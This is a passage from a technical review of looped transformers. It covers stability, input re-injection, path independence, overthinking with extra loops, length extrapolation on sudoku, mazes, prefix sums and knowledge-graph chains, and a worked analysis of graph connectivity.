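*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) proves a more general result about the forgetting problem. Without re-injection, the fixed points are the solutions of f(x) = x, where f is the whole loop. This system has as many equations as unknowns, so for almost all weights (under a mild technical assumption) the solutions are isolated points. If normalisation keeps the state within bounds, there are only finitely many. The question can determine which fixed point the loop ends in, but it can't change where the fixed points are.

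With re-injection the fixed point solves x* = f(x*, e), so it can shift smoothly as the question changes. When ρ(J) < 1, its sensitivity to the question is

dx*/de = (I − J)⁻¹ · ∂f/∂e

where I is the identity matrix. In the single-number example this reduces to 1/(1 − a).

Labovich tested the theory on single-layer transformers that learned sudoku, chess puzzles and prefix sums (the running parity of a string of bits). The models were trained with up to 30 loops and tested with 500. On the harder test problems, the best model with re-injection beat the best model without it on every task. On prefix sums, one design without re-injection averaged 95% on 32-bit strings, the training length, but no design without re-injection solved any 512-bit strings. Labovich's explanation is that a longer string gives the state more dimensions and therefore a different set of resting states, so what the model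 learned about choosing among the old ones doesn't carry over.

Outer normalisation, which rescales the state after the block has added its update, also helped the state settle. In one sudoku model, ρ(J) was 0.96 at the settled states. When Labovich removed the normalisation from the calculation at the same states, ρ(J) rose to 5.59, and in a two-layer model with a higher learning rate it rose from 0.95 to 2,130. The normalisation therefore caused most of the shrinking. Settling is still slow at 0.96. Along the slowest-fading direction, about 29% of a disturbance remains after 30 loops and about a billionth after 500.

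A settled state can also be wrong. One sudoku model with re-injection but no outer normalisation settled on four of the five puzzles that Labovich checked, yet it solved none of the hard test puzzles. The model that did best on the hard puzzles in the same comparison scored 37.1% but settled on only two of the five checked. Five puzzles are too few to estimate how often a model settles, but the first result is enough to show that stability doesn't guarantee correct answers. Labovich treats stability as necessary but not sufficient.

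### Changing only the spectral radius

Blayney and colleagues isolated the effect of ρ(A) in a 140-million-parameter Parcae model. They replaced A with a single number ρ, so each loop carried forward that fraction of the old state. They trained versions with ρ set to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, using a random number of loops with a mean of eight and a maximum of 16. They then ran these versions for up to 128 loops.

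At ρ = 1 the state kept growing, and perplexity rose once the model ran for more loops than in training. Both stayed steady in the stable versions. Attention also behaved differently. At ρ = 0.25, how widely each layer spread its attention over earlier tokens hardly changed between the 16th loop and the 128th, while at ρ = 1 it drifted far from its value in training.

All these versions received the question again on every loop, so re-injection was not enough to prevent drift at ρ = 1. The counting example likewise never settles, because it adds b on every loop. The experiment is good evidence that a spectral radius below 1 keeps extra loops from harming a model. But steady perplexity shows only that the extra loops did no harm. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether settling is desirable for reasoning or restricts it.

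### Path independence

A loop can settle every time and still give an answer that depends on where it started, because it may have several resting states for the same question. *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "path independent" for a loop that reaches the same long-run behaviour on a given question from any starting state. The halving rule is path independent, since it approaches 2 whether it starts at 0 or at 100. The counting rule is not, because its state depends on the starting value and the number of loops.

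Anil and colleagues test for path independence by running the model on two questions until their states stop changing. They then restart each question from the other's final state and run the loop again. If the model is path independent, each question reaches the same final state as before. The Asymptotic Alignment score is the average cosine similarity between the old and new final states, with a maximum of 1.

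Testing with swapped states might miss some bad starting points, so the team also used an optimiser to search for them. On mazes larger than those in training, one network had an alignment score of 0.32 but solved 87% of mazes from its usual starting state. The search found starting states from which it solved none, so its accuracy from the usual start gave little sign of how fragile it was. A second network had an alignment score of 1.00, and the search failed to reduce its 100% accuracy.

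Path independence and accuracy could be correlated because something else causes both, so Anil and colleagues also changed the training. They retrained 12 prefix-sum networks with random noise as the starting state for half of the examples, and separately with random numbers of loops. Each change increased both path independence and accuracy, while a penalty on path independence reduced both. These results make a causal link more likely, though random loop counts may also help by training the network at more depths. Huginn's training includes both noisy starting states and random depths, which may partly explain why it settles.

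A loop can be path-independent without settling to a fixed point. One of the maze networks ended in a repeating cycle of states, yet its alignment score stayed at 0.99 even under the search for bad starting states, and its accuracy was 99.98%. Path independence requires re-injecting the input, because without re-injection a loop that ended up in the same place from every start would give the same answer to every question.

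### Training a loop to settle

In *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tried several simple remedies before developing their own. They trained single-layer transformers to add four-digit numbers in four loops, then ran them for many more loops. When they normalised only inside the layer, the state kept growing until accuracy collapsed. Normalising after each update kept the state bounded, but it ended in states that gave wrong answers. Adding unlooped layers before and after the block made little difference.

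A penalty on the distance between successive states did little either. It encourages small steps along the path the model takes in training, but it doesn't ensure that the loop pulls nearby states back to that path. Training with random loop counts preserved accuracy much better, although the state still drifted.

Their method, STARS, combines random loop counts with a penalty on the Jacobian. For a loop count t drawn at random, the training loss is

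(1 − λ)·L(t) + λ·‖J·v‖²

where L(t) is the usual prediction loss after t loops, λ is 0.1 and v is a vector of length 1. Computing the eigenvalues of J directly would be impractical. With 500 tokens and 2,000 numbers per token, J would have a trillion entries. STARS instead starts with a random vector, multiplies it by J and rescales the result to get v. Repeating this many times would usually turn v towards the direction of the largest eigenvalue, at which point ‖J·v‖ would equal the spectral radius. STARS does it just once, because more repetitions cost more and can produce abnormal gradients. The result is a noisy estimate, so the penalty probably discourages amplification in general more than it controls the spectral radius itself.

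On addition, the STARS model stayed at 100% accuracy as the loop count increased, and its state reached a stable fixed point. This is a little surprising given Labovich's theorem, since the addition model has no re-injection. The explanation may be that the model only has to choose among a limited set of fixed points, because each digit of the answer has just ten possible values.

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned Ouro 1.4B on 400,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, in per cent.

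| Model | 2 loops | 4 loops | 8 loops | Change from 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Ouro 1.4B | 64.52 | 67.41 | 55.09 | −12.32 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 65.25 | 70.46 | 52.97 | −17.49 |
| STARS | 66.90 | 74.18 | 65.55 | −8.63 |

STARS halved the drop that followed plain fine-tuning and raised the peak, but it didn't stop overthinking. Eight loops was also within its training range, since its loop counts were drawn from 1 to 16, so the remaining drop of almost nine points isn't a failure to extrapolate to unfamiliar depths. In separate tests, random loop counts and the Jacobian penalty each slowed the decline alone, and combining them generally worked best.

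Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, build the shrinking into the architecture instead. In their model, FPRM, each attention or feed-forward step scales down the old state before adding its own output, and the model scales the state down again between loops as it re-injects the question:

- within a loop: x ← α₁·x + β₁·f(norm(x))
- between loops: x ← α₂·x + β₂·e

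Here f is the attention or feed-forward computation, and α₁ and α₂ lie between 0 and 1. With suitable values of β₁ and β₂, the state stays bounded for any input. Convergence needs a stronger condition. If λ is the largest factor by which one pass through the block can stretch the difference between two states, then α₂·λ < 1 guarantees that the loop reaches the same fixed point from every starting state, which makes it path independent by construction. Movahedi and colleagues don't enforce this condition, because too much shrinking would limit what the model can compute. They start with a small α₂ and let training adjust it.

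For some inputs, the trained model circles its fixed point without reaching it. To prevent this, Movahedi and colleagues mix each new state with the previous one:

x(t+1) = η·F(x(t)) + (1 − η)·x(t)

where F is one full loop and η is between 0 and 1. This leaves the fixed points where they were but changes each eigenvalue μ of the Jacobian to 1 − η + ημ. An eigenvalue of −1.2, which makes the state overshoot further on every loop, becomes −0.1 when η = 0.5. The remedy doesn't work for an eigenvalue of 1.2, because the new value stays above 1 for every η.

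With 7 million parameters, FPRM solved 94.2% of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a set of difficult sudokus. The Tiny Reasoning Model (TRM), an earlier looped model of the same size, had a reported score of 74.7%. Movahedi and colleagues also ran FPRM far beyond its training depth and compared it with a version that used outer normalisation in place of the scaling. Both improved with more loops, but FPRM kept improving until it had used almost twice as much computation. The states of the two versions had settled to a similar degree, so the difference must have another cause. Movahedi and colleagues attribute it to how well information passes through many layers.

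On a task of tracking repeated shuffles of five objects, FPRM trained on sequences of 32 shuffles and scored 98.1% on sequences of 128, while TRM scored 45.8%. But TRM reached 91.4% when Movahedi and colleagues added a small convolution layer, which combines neighbouring positions, so most of the gap had little to do with stability.

### Whether a stable loop can keep computing

A model whose state has stopped changing can't compute anything new in extra loops. That is harmless if the answer is already complete, but some tasks need every loop to do further work. Anil and colleagues gave the example of a weather simulation, where running longer produces the weather for a later day rather than a better forecast for the same day.

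Kavuncu and Hafez (2026), in *LSTM-UT*, studied this kind of task using Rule 30, a cellular automaton. It consists of a ring of cells, here 64, that each hold 0 or 1. At each step, a cell's new value is

left neighbour XOR (the cell itself OR right neighbour)

Kavuncu and Hafez trained models that had to perform one step per loop. They used 1 to 12 loops in training, scoring only the final row, and then ran the models for 60 loops. The correct state changes from step to step, so a model that settles has failed.

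In the plain looped transformer, each loop adds an update Δ(x) to the old state. It kept at least 95% of rows entirely correct until somewhere between 18 and 31 loops, depending on the training run, and got none right at 60. Kavuncu and Hafez then made a single change:

x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t) + Δ(x(t))

With this decay, the model got more than 99% of rows right at 60 loops. The residual scaling from Fixed-Point Reasoners worked as well, even though it was designed to make a loop settle.

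The table compares these models with several others. LSTM-UT adds a separate memory vector and uses gates, which are learned multipliers between 0 and 1 that depend on the input, to control what the model stores, keeps and reads. For the last column, Kavuncu and Hafez used a different task and trained new copies of most designs to run up to 20 steps and then reproduce an earlier row.

| Design | Rows correct at 60 loops (%) | Loops needed to halve a small error | Earlier rows recalled (%) |
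|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 0.00 | 39 | 53.75 |
| Plain loop with re-injection | 0.00 | 32 | not tested |
| Decay of 0.9 | 99.56 | 6 | 53.71 |
| Decay of 0.5 | 99.98 | 1 | 44.67 |
| Fixed-Point Reasoners scaling | 99.95 | 1 | 39.99 |
| Gated update | 0.00 | 95 | 70.46 |
| Gated update with decay of 0.9 | 41.25 | 7 | 53.02 |
| LSTM-UT | 99.67 | 4 | 67.64 |

The decay works because it shrinks old errors while the block keeps adding new content. Kavuncu and Hafez measured tiny errors and found that each loop multiplies them by about 0.91, almost exactly the 0.9 that the multiplier alone would produce. In the plain loop the multiplier is 1, so any error that the block doesn't correct stays in the state. A spectral radius of A below 1 therefore makes old content fade, but R determines whether the whole state comes to rest or keeps moving.

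Errors can shrink even though Rule 30 is chaotic and changing one cell soon alters much of the row. The hidden state represents the cells with continuous numbers, so an error too small to flip a cell can fade before it does any damage. Once a cell has flipped, the correct row is lost for good, but the model may still go back to applying Rule 30 correctly to its own, now incorrect, row. Kavuncu and Hafez tested for this recovery by disturbing the states strongly enough to flip cells. In the six designs with a decaying state that reached 60 loops in every training run, 52% to 94% of the damaged runs recovered, compared with at most 10% in the three designs with neither decay nor a separate memory.

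Re-injecting the original row did not fix the plain loop, because the next row depends on the current row, not the original. Reducing small errors didn't always keep a model working at extra loops either. The gated model with decay reduced them nearly as fast as the model with decay alone, but only two of its five training runs still worked at 60 loops.

The objection holds for loops that reach a fixed point, but not for every method that stabilises a loop. The evidence comes from transformers with fewer than 100,000 parameters on one deterministic task, so it doesn't show that a language model could keep reasoning in the same way.

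Stabilizing the loop also seems to hurt recall. A decay of 0.9 made no difference to recall in the plain loop, but stronger decay lowered it by 9 points, and the scaling from Fixed-Point Reasoners lowered it by 14. The sizes of these drops are uncertain because each design had only three training runs. A fixed decay weakens all stored information at the same rate, including earlier results that the model will need again. LSTM-UT, whose gates can keep some information longer than the rest, was the only design that did well on both tasks.

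## Using more loops to solve problems longer than those in training

A looped model that can run for more steps than it did in training might learn from short problems and then solve longer ones by looping more. The early experiments on this used small convolutional networks instead of language models. A convolutional layer updates each position from that position and its immediate neighbours, so the same weights work on an input of any size.

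Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained networks that repeat a block of four layers. For prefix sums, where the network computes the running parity of a bit string, they trained on 32-bit strings and tested on strings of up to 48 bits. For mazes, where the network marks the shortest path, they trained on 9×9 grids and tested on 13×13 grids. For chess, they trained on 600,000 easy puzzles and tested on harder ones.

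Networks that ran ten loops in both training and testing solved 31% of 40-bit strings, but extra loops at test time could raise accuracy on longer strings to more than 90%. Maze networks trained with 20 loops solved about half of the larger mazes, and five more loops raised this to more than 70%. The gains on chess were smaller.

Extra depth alone doesn't explain the gains on prefix sums. Schwarzschild and colleagues also trained ordinary networks with 132, 264 and 528 layers, each layer with its own weights, and the best of these solved 53% of 40-bit strings. Each layer moves information by one position, so the ten-loop networks' 44 layers could carry the first bit to the end of a 40-bit string, and limited reach doesn't explain their failures either. Reusing the same weights seems to push a network towards learning a step it can usefully repeat.

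For each problem, the team scored the answer from whichever loop gave the highest confidence. This can hide errors introduced by later loops, because a correct answer still counts if the network later changes it to a wrong one. In one of their maze examples, the output was correct at the seventh and eighth loops, but a few pixels were wrong by the ninth.

### Overthinking and two remedies

Much of the same team then ran these networks for far more loops in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022). Accuracy often peaked and then fell, sometimes collapsing completely, which they called overthinking. For some networks trained on 32-bit strings, accuracy also fell this way on 24-bit strings, so extra loops could reduce accuracy even on problems shorter than those in training.

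One remedy was input re-injection, which they call recall. It changes the update from φ(n) = r(φ(n−1)), where φ is the state and r is the repeated block, to

φ(n) = r([φ(n−1), x])

The brackets mean that the network stacks the question x onto the state, and an added convolutional layer reduces the stack to the state's usual size.

The other remedy, progressive loss, changes the training. When a network always starts from the question and always runs m loops, it can learn steps that work only at a particular point in the sequence. Progressive loss makes this harder by training the block to continue from its own partial solutions. Each training update works as follows:

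1. Draw a random number n from 0 to m − 1, and a random number k from 1 to m − n.
2. Run n loops and treat the resulting state as a fixed starting point, without adjusting the weights for what happened in those loops.
3. Run k more loops and compute the prediction loss, L(prog).
4. Separately run all m loops from the question and compute the usual loss, L(full).
5. Update the weights to reduce (1 − α)·L(full) + α·L(prog).

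With m = 30, for example, the draw might be n = 12 and k = 7. The network then has to give the answer after 19 loops, but only the last seven affect the update. Because the state after 12 loops may contain errors, the block has to learn to improve it. The weight α was 1 for prefix sums, 0.5 for chess and 0.01 for mazes.

The table gives the peak accuracy in per cent, with the loop at which it occurred in brackets. All the networks trained on 32-bit strings or 9×9 mazes, with at most 30 loops.

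| Remedy | 48-bit strings | 512-bit strings | 13×13 mazes | 59×59 mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 94.61 (42) | 0.00 | 85.59 (40) | 0.00 |
| Progressive loss | 97.73 (27) | 11.26 (171) | 86.08 (38) | 0.00 |
| Re-injection | 99.97 (46) | 96.19 (466) | 99.94 (94) | 82.72 (999) |
| Both | 99.96 (26) | 97.12 (237) | 99.88 (70) | 97.30 (984) |

Re-injection improved length extrapolation far more than progressive loss did. On prefix sums with re-injection, progressive loss added little to peak accuracy, but it halved the number of loops needed to reach the peak on 512-bit strings. On the 59×59 mazes, progressive loss raised average accuracy by about 15 points and made results much more consistent across training runs.

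After these peaks, accuracy on 48-bit strings and 13×13 mazes fell sharply in networks without re-injection and stayed level in networks with it. On chess, accuracy held at about 83% with both remedies, while the other looped networks declined badly after about 70 loops.

The 512-bit test also shows why accuracy at the training budget can be misleading. The last output bit depends on the first input bit, 511 positions away. A network with re-injection has five layers in its loop and four outside it, so 30 loops can carry information across only about 154 positions. It would need about 100 loops to solve these strings, even if it had learned a perfect step.

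Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the networks kept comparing their state with the question. They ran a network on one maze for 50 loops, then gave its state to the same network working on a second maze. Networks with re-injection recovered and solved the second maze in 97% of cases, or 100% with progressive loss as well. This fits the idea that the state moves towards a fixed point set by the question. Networks without re-injection scored 0%, which was inevitable because replacing their state removed their only copy of the second maze.

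The averages leave out networks that failed to reach 99% accuracy on their training data, including about half of the chess networks. The evidence that progressive loss works better when n is drawn at random is also weak. Networks with re-injection solved 97.12% of 512-bit strings when trained with random n and 90.27% when n was always zero, but the standard deviations were 1.88 and 5.95 points, respectively.

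### Varying task length and the number of loops separately

To separate the effect of longer problems from that of more loops, an experimenter has to test the model at every problem length with every number of loops.

In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, Chen (2026) used more loops to solve problems longer than those in training. The model is a looped transformer that judges whether a directed path connects two nodes of a graph. Task length is the number of edges on the path, or hops. Training covered one to five hops and five to eight loops. Each node can attend only to itself and its neighbours, so one loop carries information across at most one edge. The grid gives approximate accuracy in per cent, and guessing would score 50%.

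| Task length | 3 loops | 5 loops | 8 loops | 12 loops | 20 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hops | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 hops | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 hops | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 hops | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

With the same weights, the model solves eight-hop problems when given eight loops, but its accuracy collapses between five and eight hops when given only five. An experimenter who tested only with five loops might therefore wrongly conclude that the model couldn't handle longer paths. At ten hops, accuracy stays at chance even with 20 loops, so a shortage of loops can't explain the failure. Testing ten-hop problems with only ten loops would also reveal the failure, but it wouldn't show whether a few more loops might have fixed it.

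A model with hidden states twice as wide solved 84% of ten-hop problems, which suggests that the limit came from the model's capacity. The model adds a learned vector for each loop number, and the vectors for loops beyond the eighth were never trained. Chen ruled out these untrained vectors as the cause, because replacing them with zeros or with the last trained vector changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

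The sharp boundary in the grid comes from the restriction on attention. On nested true-or-false expressions, where tokens could attend to the whole input, accuracy rose gradually as loops were added. That model, trained on expressions nested up to eight levels deep, still scored above 90% at 14 levels. A hop or a level of nesting therefore doesn't always take one loop, and the number of loops it takes depends on the model and the task.

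Chen found that training a model to answer too early is risky. In one version of the wider graph model, predictions after every loop received a tenth of the training weight. This version scored 69.4% on 12-hop problems after a single loop, before information from the start of the path could have arrived, so it must have used a shortcut, such as how densely the graph was connected. Its accuracy on 10-hop problems fell from 84% to 50%.

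Progressive loss also sometimes trains networks to answer after only one loop, yet it improved Bansal and colleagues' networks. For prefix sums, the reason may be that networks can't guess the parity of random bits before information about those bits reaches them. Mazes may offer more clues for guessing, which could be why progressive loss worked best there with a weight of only 0.01.

### Longer chains of facts

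In the tasks so far, the input contains everything the model needs. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) studies chains of facts that a model stores in its weights. For example, "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*" is a two-hop question because the model has to recall that John Lennon performed the song and then that Yoko Ono was his spouse.

Looping helps because each pass can use the same stored facts. In an ordinary transformer, the later layers can't look up a fact stored only in the early layers. Kohli and colleagues tested this with two-hop questions built from facts that had never appeared in a chain during training. An ordinary eight-layer transformer failed on these questions, while a four-layer block run twice learned to answer them, but only after very long training.

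The experiments on longer chains use an artificial knowledge graph of 200 entities and ten relations. Each prompt lists a starting entity followed by k relations, and the model must give the entity they lead to. The model repeats a four-layer block without re-injection, and the training loss covers only the final answer.

Their original dataset had a serious flaw. Models trained on chains of up to 40 hops did well even at 80 hops, which looked like length extrapolation. But when the team swapped hidden states between two 60-hop questions, the swaps that changed the answer most were concentrated near the end of the chain. The last few relations were often enough to predict the answer, presumably because chains with different starting points tended to merge. The real task length was therefore much shorter than the number of hops. In the corrected dataset, each relation is a permutation, which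 sends no two entities to the same one, so chains that follow the same relations from different starting points can never merge.

Training followed a curriculum that began with single facts and two-hop chains. Once the model scored 95% on unseen two-hop questions, the team added three-hop chains, and so on, while continuing to train on the earlier material. Training stopped when the model couldn't reach 95% at the next length. One model needed more than 1.3 million weight updates to master chains of up to four hops, but very few more to reach 19 hops. Most of the difficulty seems to be in learning the step itself, after which the model learns longer chains quickly.

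Some models trained with a fixed number of loops, from one to eight. Others used sampled depth, with a number between two and eight drawn for each small batch. A model trained with six loops learned chains of up to 13 hops and reached 17 with extra loops at test time. One trained with eight loops learned 16 hops and reached 24 with extra loops. Without extra loops, no model did well on chains longer than those it had learned. Extra loops helped only the models trained with more than four loops.

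The eight-loop model could have reached further because it had trained with more loops or because the curriculum had given it longer chains. To separate these explanations, Kohli and colleagues trained new models on the same data, with chains of at most 12 hops. The new six-loop model reached only 14 hops, while the new eight-loop model still reached 19. Since both had seen the same chains, training with more loops must have made the difference.

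The model with sampled depth reached 19 hops on this data, the same as the eight-loop model, but under the curriculum it had learned longer chains during training. Kohli and colleagues conclude that the largest number of loops in training determines how far a model can extrapolate, and that sampling helps the model learn from longer chains within that limit.

Here too, the number of hops differs from the number of loops. The six-loop model handled 12-hop chains in training, an average of two hops per loop. If the eight-loop model still averaged 1.5 hops per loop, as it did in training, it would need about 13 loops for 19 hops.

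Other experiments also suggest that extra training loops help mainly on unfamiliar problems. In *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026), accuracy on problems like those in training levelled off at about two loops, while accuracy on problems outside the training distribution kept rising until about 36. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* reports that more training loops widen the range of loop counts that work at test time. But the benefit may not keep growing. When Kohli and colleagues raised the maximum sampled depth from 8 to 12 and then 16, the longest chain a model could solve did not consistently grow relative to the longest chain it had learned.

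A looped model can still go through the intended intermediate steps on chains longer than those in training. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) describes a looped model trained on a similar knowledge-graph task with at most 12 hops. On 15-hop chains, its hidden states still contained the correct intermediate entity.

### How the answer weakens before it is lost

Kohli and colleagues tracked the effect of extra loops using the logit margin, which is the correct answer's score before the softmax minus the highest score of any wrong answer. The model's answer is correct as long as this margin is above zero.

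In every plotted model and at every chain length, the average margin rose with the number of loops, peaked, and then fell steadily. The peak was lower for longer chains. The margin fell much more slowly in the model trained with sampled depth than in those trained with fixed depth.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each extra loop reduces the margin by 0.5. A short chain with a peak margin of 10 would stay correct for almost 20 more loops, while a long chain with a peak margin of 3 would last only about six. The same decline per loop can therefore leave accuracy on short chains unchanged while greatly reducing it on long ones. If sampled depth cut the decline to 0.1 per loop, the long chain would last about 30 loops. The average margin can also stay positive after the margins on many individual questions have fallen below zero, so it doesn't predict accuracy on its own.

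On long chains, the sampled-depth model stopped improving beyond 15 loops, which Kohli and colleagues describe as overthinking. But a plateau is not a drop in accuracy, and in three separate training runs the accuracy of sampled-depth models held up well as loops were added. The falling margin suggests that extra loops may still be making these models worse in ways that accuracy doesn't measure.

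How much a model overthinks also varies between training runs. Kohli and colleagues normally started training with some weights at zero, so that the untrained block left its input unchanged. They also trained a five-loop model five times from ordinary random weights. Three of the resulting models solved longer chains with extra loops but lost accuracy when they ran for too long. A fourth solved longer chains and stayed stable, and the fifth was stable but gained nothing from extra loops. A model can therefore have either stability or length extrapolation without the other, even when the design and data are the same.

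Looped transformers trained on binary addition also vary between runs. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, some runs stayed accurate on inputs far longer than those in training, while others collapsed on inputs only slightly longer. The standard deviation of accuracy on longer inputs was 8.7 percentage points with a fixed 20 loops and 12.2 points with loops matched to the input length, but less than one point for ordinary transformers, mainly because they all extrapolated badly. With this much variation among looped models, a single successful run is weak evidence that a design extrapolates.

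### Whether re-injection prevents overthinking

Bansal and colleagues found that re-injection stopped overthinking on prefix sums and mazes. Kohli and colleagues report in one sentence, without figures, that it did not solve the problem in their task. It is therefore unclear whether re-injection had no effect or too small an effect, and whether they judged it by accuracy or by the logit margin.

The tasks differ in where the necessary information is. Re-injection gives a maze network the whole problem again on every loop, but it gives the knowledge-graph model only the starting entity and the relations. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) found that re-injection gave 730-million-parameter language models their clearest gains on tasks that rely heavily on information in the prompt. This difference in where the information is may be part of the explanation, but the knowledge-graph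 model's stored facts are in its weights and available on every loop, so with re-injection it also has all the information it needs to start again.

The prefix-sum and knowledge-graph tasks also both require following a chain of permutations. In the prefix-sum task, which computes parity, the permutations act on two values, where a 0 leaves the current value alone and a 1 flips it. The knowledge-graph task has 200 entities and ten permutations. But training on the prefix-sum task scores the running result at every position, while Kohli and colleagues scored only the end of the chain.

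This difference in scoring could matter a great deal, because a block that has learned the correct parity at every position can check each value against its left neighbour and the re-injected bit, and repair any that are wrong. The knowledge-graph model never gets direct feedback about which entity it should hold partway along a chain, so it may reach the right answer without learning to repair a wrong intermediate result.

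Progressive loss is another possible reason. It trains a network to continue from states it has already processed many times, while Kohli and colleagues always started from the question. Re-injection prevented overthinking on prefix sums and mazes without progressive loss, but needed it on chess. The change from convolutions to attention seems a less likely cause, since Labovich's transformers with re-injection also extrapolated on prefix sums. Adding re-injection, progressive loss and scores for intermediate entities to the knowledge-graph model one at a time would help to identify the cause.

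Results on sudoku make it doubtful that re-injection is enough in general. Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, ran a version of the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which receives the puzzle on every loop. Every puzzle has the same 81 cells, so only the number of loops changed. Accuracy peaked at 62.2% after 468 layer passes and fell to 58.1% after 1,872. In one group of puzzles the model had solved, 19.7% were wrong again 36 updates later. Overall accuracy fell much less, presumably because the model solved other puzzles in the meantime.

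Re-injection gives the model the original clues again, but not the deductions it has already made from them. Li and colleagues therefore changed how the model carries its state forward:

h(t) = h(t−1) + γ(t)·(z(t) − h(t−1))

Here z(t) is the block's latest output, and γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on a learned score for that output. A higher γ replaces more of the old state. On average, γ was about 0.40 while the model was searching, jumped to 0.91 when it found the solution, and then settled at 0.56. The new model kept all the solutions in the same group of puzzles, and its accuracy was 90.9% after 1,872 layer passes.

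However, extra loops don't always lower TRM's accuracy. When Li and colleagues retrained it with its original recipe, it scored 83.65% after 24,960 layer passes, compared with 73.6% in its standard test. The effect of extra loops can therefore depend on how the same basic design was trained.

A model can also avoid overthinking without re-injection, at least for some loops beyond those used in training. Chen's model for nested expressions reads the expression only once. It trained with 4 to 16 loops, and its accuracy did not fall when it ran for 24. Chen attributes this stability to a gate that starts training by keeping 88% of the old state on each loop. But on expressions nested more deeply than those in training, a version without the gate scored 97%, while the version with it scored 95%. Training with a random number of loops may have mattered more, as it seems to have for Kohli and colleagues.

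## A solvable case: graph connectivity and the finite range of useful loops

For one very simple looped transformer, a formula gives the useful range of loop counts in advance, whereas the experiments described so far could find it only by trying different counts. Huitao Yang, Jianhao Huang and colleagues derived the formula in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* for a task called graph connectivity. The model receives a graph of N vertices, some of them joined by edges, and must decide for every pair of vertices whether a path connects them. This is equivalent to deciding which vertices share a component, a group of vertices that are connected to each other and cut off from the rest.

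### Why each loop triples the distance

The input is an N × N matrix P that describes a random walk. The entry in row i and column j is the chance that a walker at vertex i is at vertex j one step later. The walker stays put at least half the time and otherwise moves to a neighbour. Raising P to the power m gives the chances after m steps. Since the walker can't leave its component, the entries for unconnected pairs stay at zero. Every entry within a component of s vertices approaches 1/s as m grows. The training target is Π, the matrix of these limiting values.

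The model repeats a single attention layer with weight matrices W and V:

H(t+1) = normalise[(H(t)·W·H(t)ᵀ)·H(t)·V], with H(0) = P

The normalisation rescales each row to sum to 1. H appears three times on the right because attention uses the state to compute its queries, keys and values. If W and V did nothing, each loop would cube the state, giving P³, P⁹, P²⁷ and so on. Each loop therefore triples the number of steps the walker has taken, and six loops cover 729 steps.

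Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a more realistic looped transformer can also solve connectivity, using a number of loops that grows only as the logarithm of the input length. They showed that suitable weights exist, but not whether training finds them.

The walker must be able to reach every vertex in the component and be about equally likely to be at each one. The ends of a 16-vertex path are 15 edges apart, so three loops, which cover 27 steps, are enough to get from one end to the other. But a random walk spreads slowly, and its probabilities take hundreds of steps to become nearly equal across such a path.

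### What training settles on

Let E be the matrix whose entries are all 1/N, which treats every pair of vertices alike. Yang, Huang and colleagues start training with weights of the form W = a(I − E) + bE and V = c(I − E) + dE, where a, b, c and d are positive, and prove that training preserves this form. The output then depends on the weights only through one ratio, γ = ac/(bd):

H(t) = q(t)·P^(3^t) + (1 − q(t))·E, where q(t) = γ^((3^t − 1)/2)

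The state is a mixture of the graph's random walk, with weight q, and the uniform matrix E, with weight 1 − q. The uniform part never appears if γ is exactly 1, but if γ is even slightly lower, it grows with every loop because the exponent increases through 1, 4, 13, 40, 121.

Training at K loops pushes γ below 1 because the walk is usually unfinished after 3^K steps. Two averages over the training graphs determine the result. The propagation error δ is the squared difference between P^(3^K) and the target, summed over all entries. The other average, κ, is the number of components minus one. The training loss works out as

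½·[κ·(1 − q)² + δ·q²]

where q is the weight on the graph after K loops. The first term penalises the model for blurring the components together, and the second penalises it for relying on an unfinished walk. The best compromise is q = κ/(κ + δ), which means

γ = (1 + δ/κ)^(−2/(3^K − 1))

Blending in some of the uniform matrix reduces the loss at K loops, but it does harm when it repeats on every extra loop.

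The proof that training reaches this γ assumes that every relabelling of a training graph's vertices is equally likely, that some training graphs are disconnected, and that the weights start in the symmetric form above. It also assumes that training follows the exact average gradient over the whole distribution, as if the data were unlimited. The main theorem covers continuous training, and a second covers ordinary gradient descent with small enough steps.

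### The two ends of the useful range

After T loops, the model gives each pair of vertices a score, H(i,j)/√(H(i,i)·H(j,j)), and classifies the pair as connected if the score exceeds a threshold τ. It can fail by scoring a connected pair too low or an unconnected pair too high.

Connected pairs set the lower end. Let s be the size of the largest component and ρ the largest eigenvalue of P below 1. After m steps, the entries within a component differ from their limiting values by at most ρ^m, so all connected pairs pass the threshold once

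T > log₃( ln[s(1 + τ)/(1 − τ)] / (−ln ρ) )

The right-hand side depends on the test graph and the threshold but not on training. Yang, Huang and colleagues use it to measure how hard a graph is. Long paths have ρ close to 1 and need many loops.

Unconnected pairs set the upper end. Their random-walk entries are zero, so their scores come entirely from the uniform part. What matters is the ratio of the uniform weight to the graph weight:

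u(T) = (1 − q(T))/q(T) = (1 + δ/κ)^((3^T − 1)/(3^K − 1)) − 1

The score of an unconnected pair is at most u/(N/s + u), which stays below the threshold as long as u < τN/((1 − τ)s). Solving for T gives

T < log₃( 1 + (3^K − 1)/ln(1 + δ/κ) · ln[1 + τN/((1 − τ)s)] )

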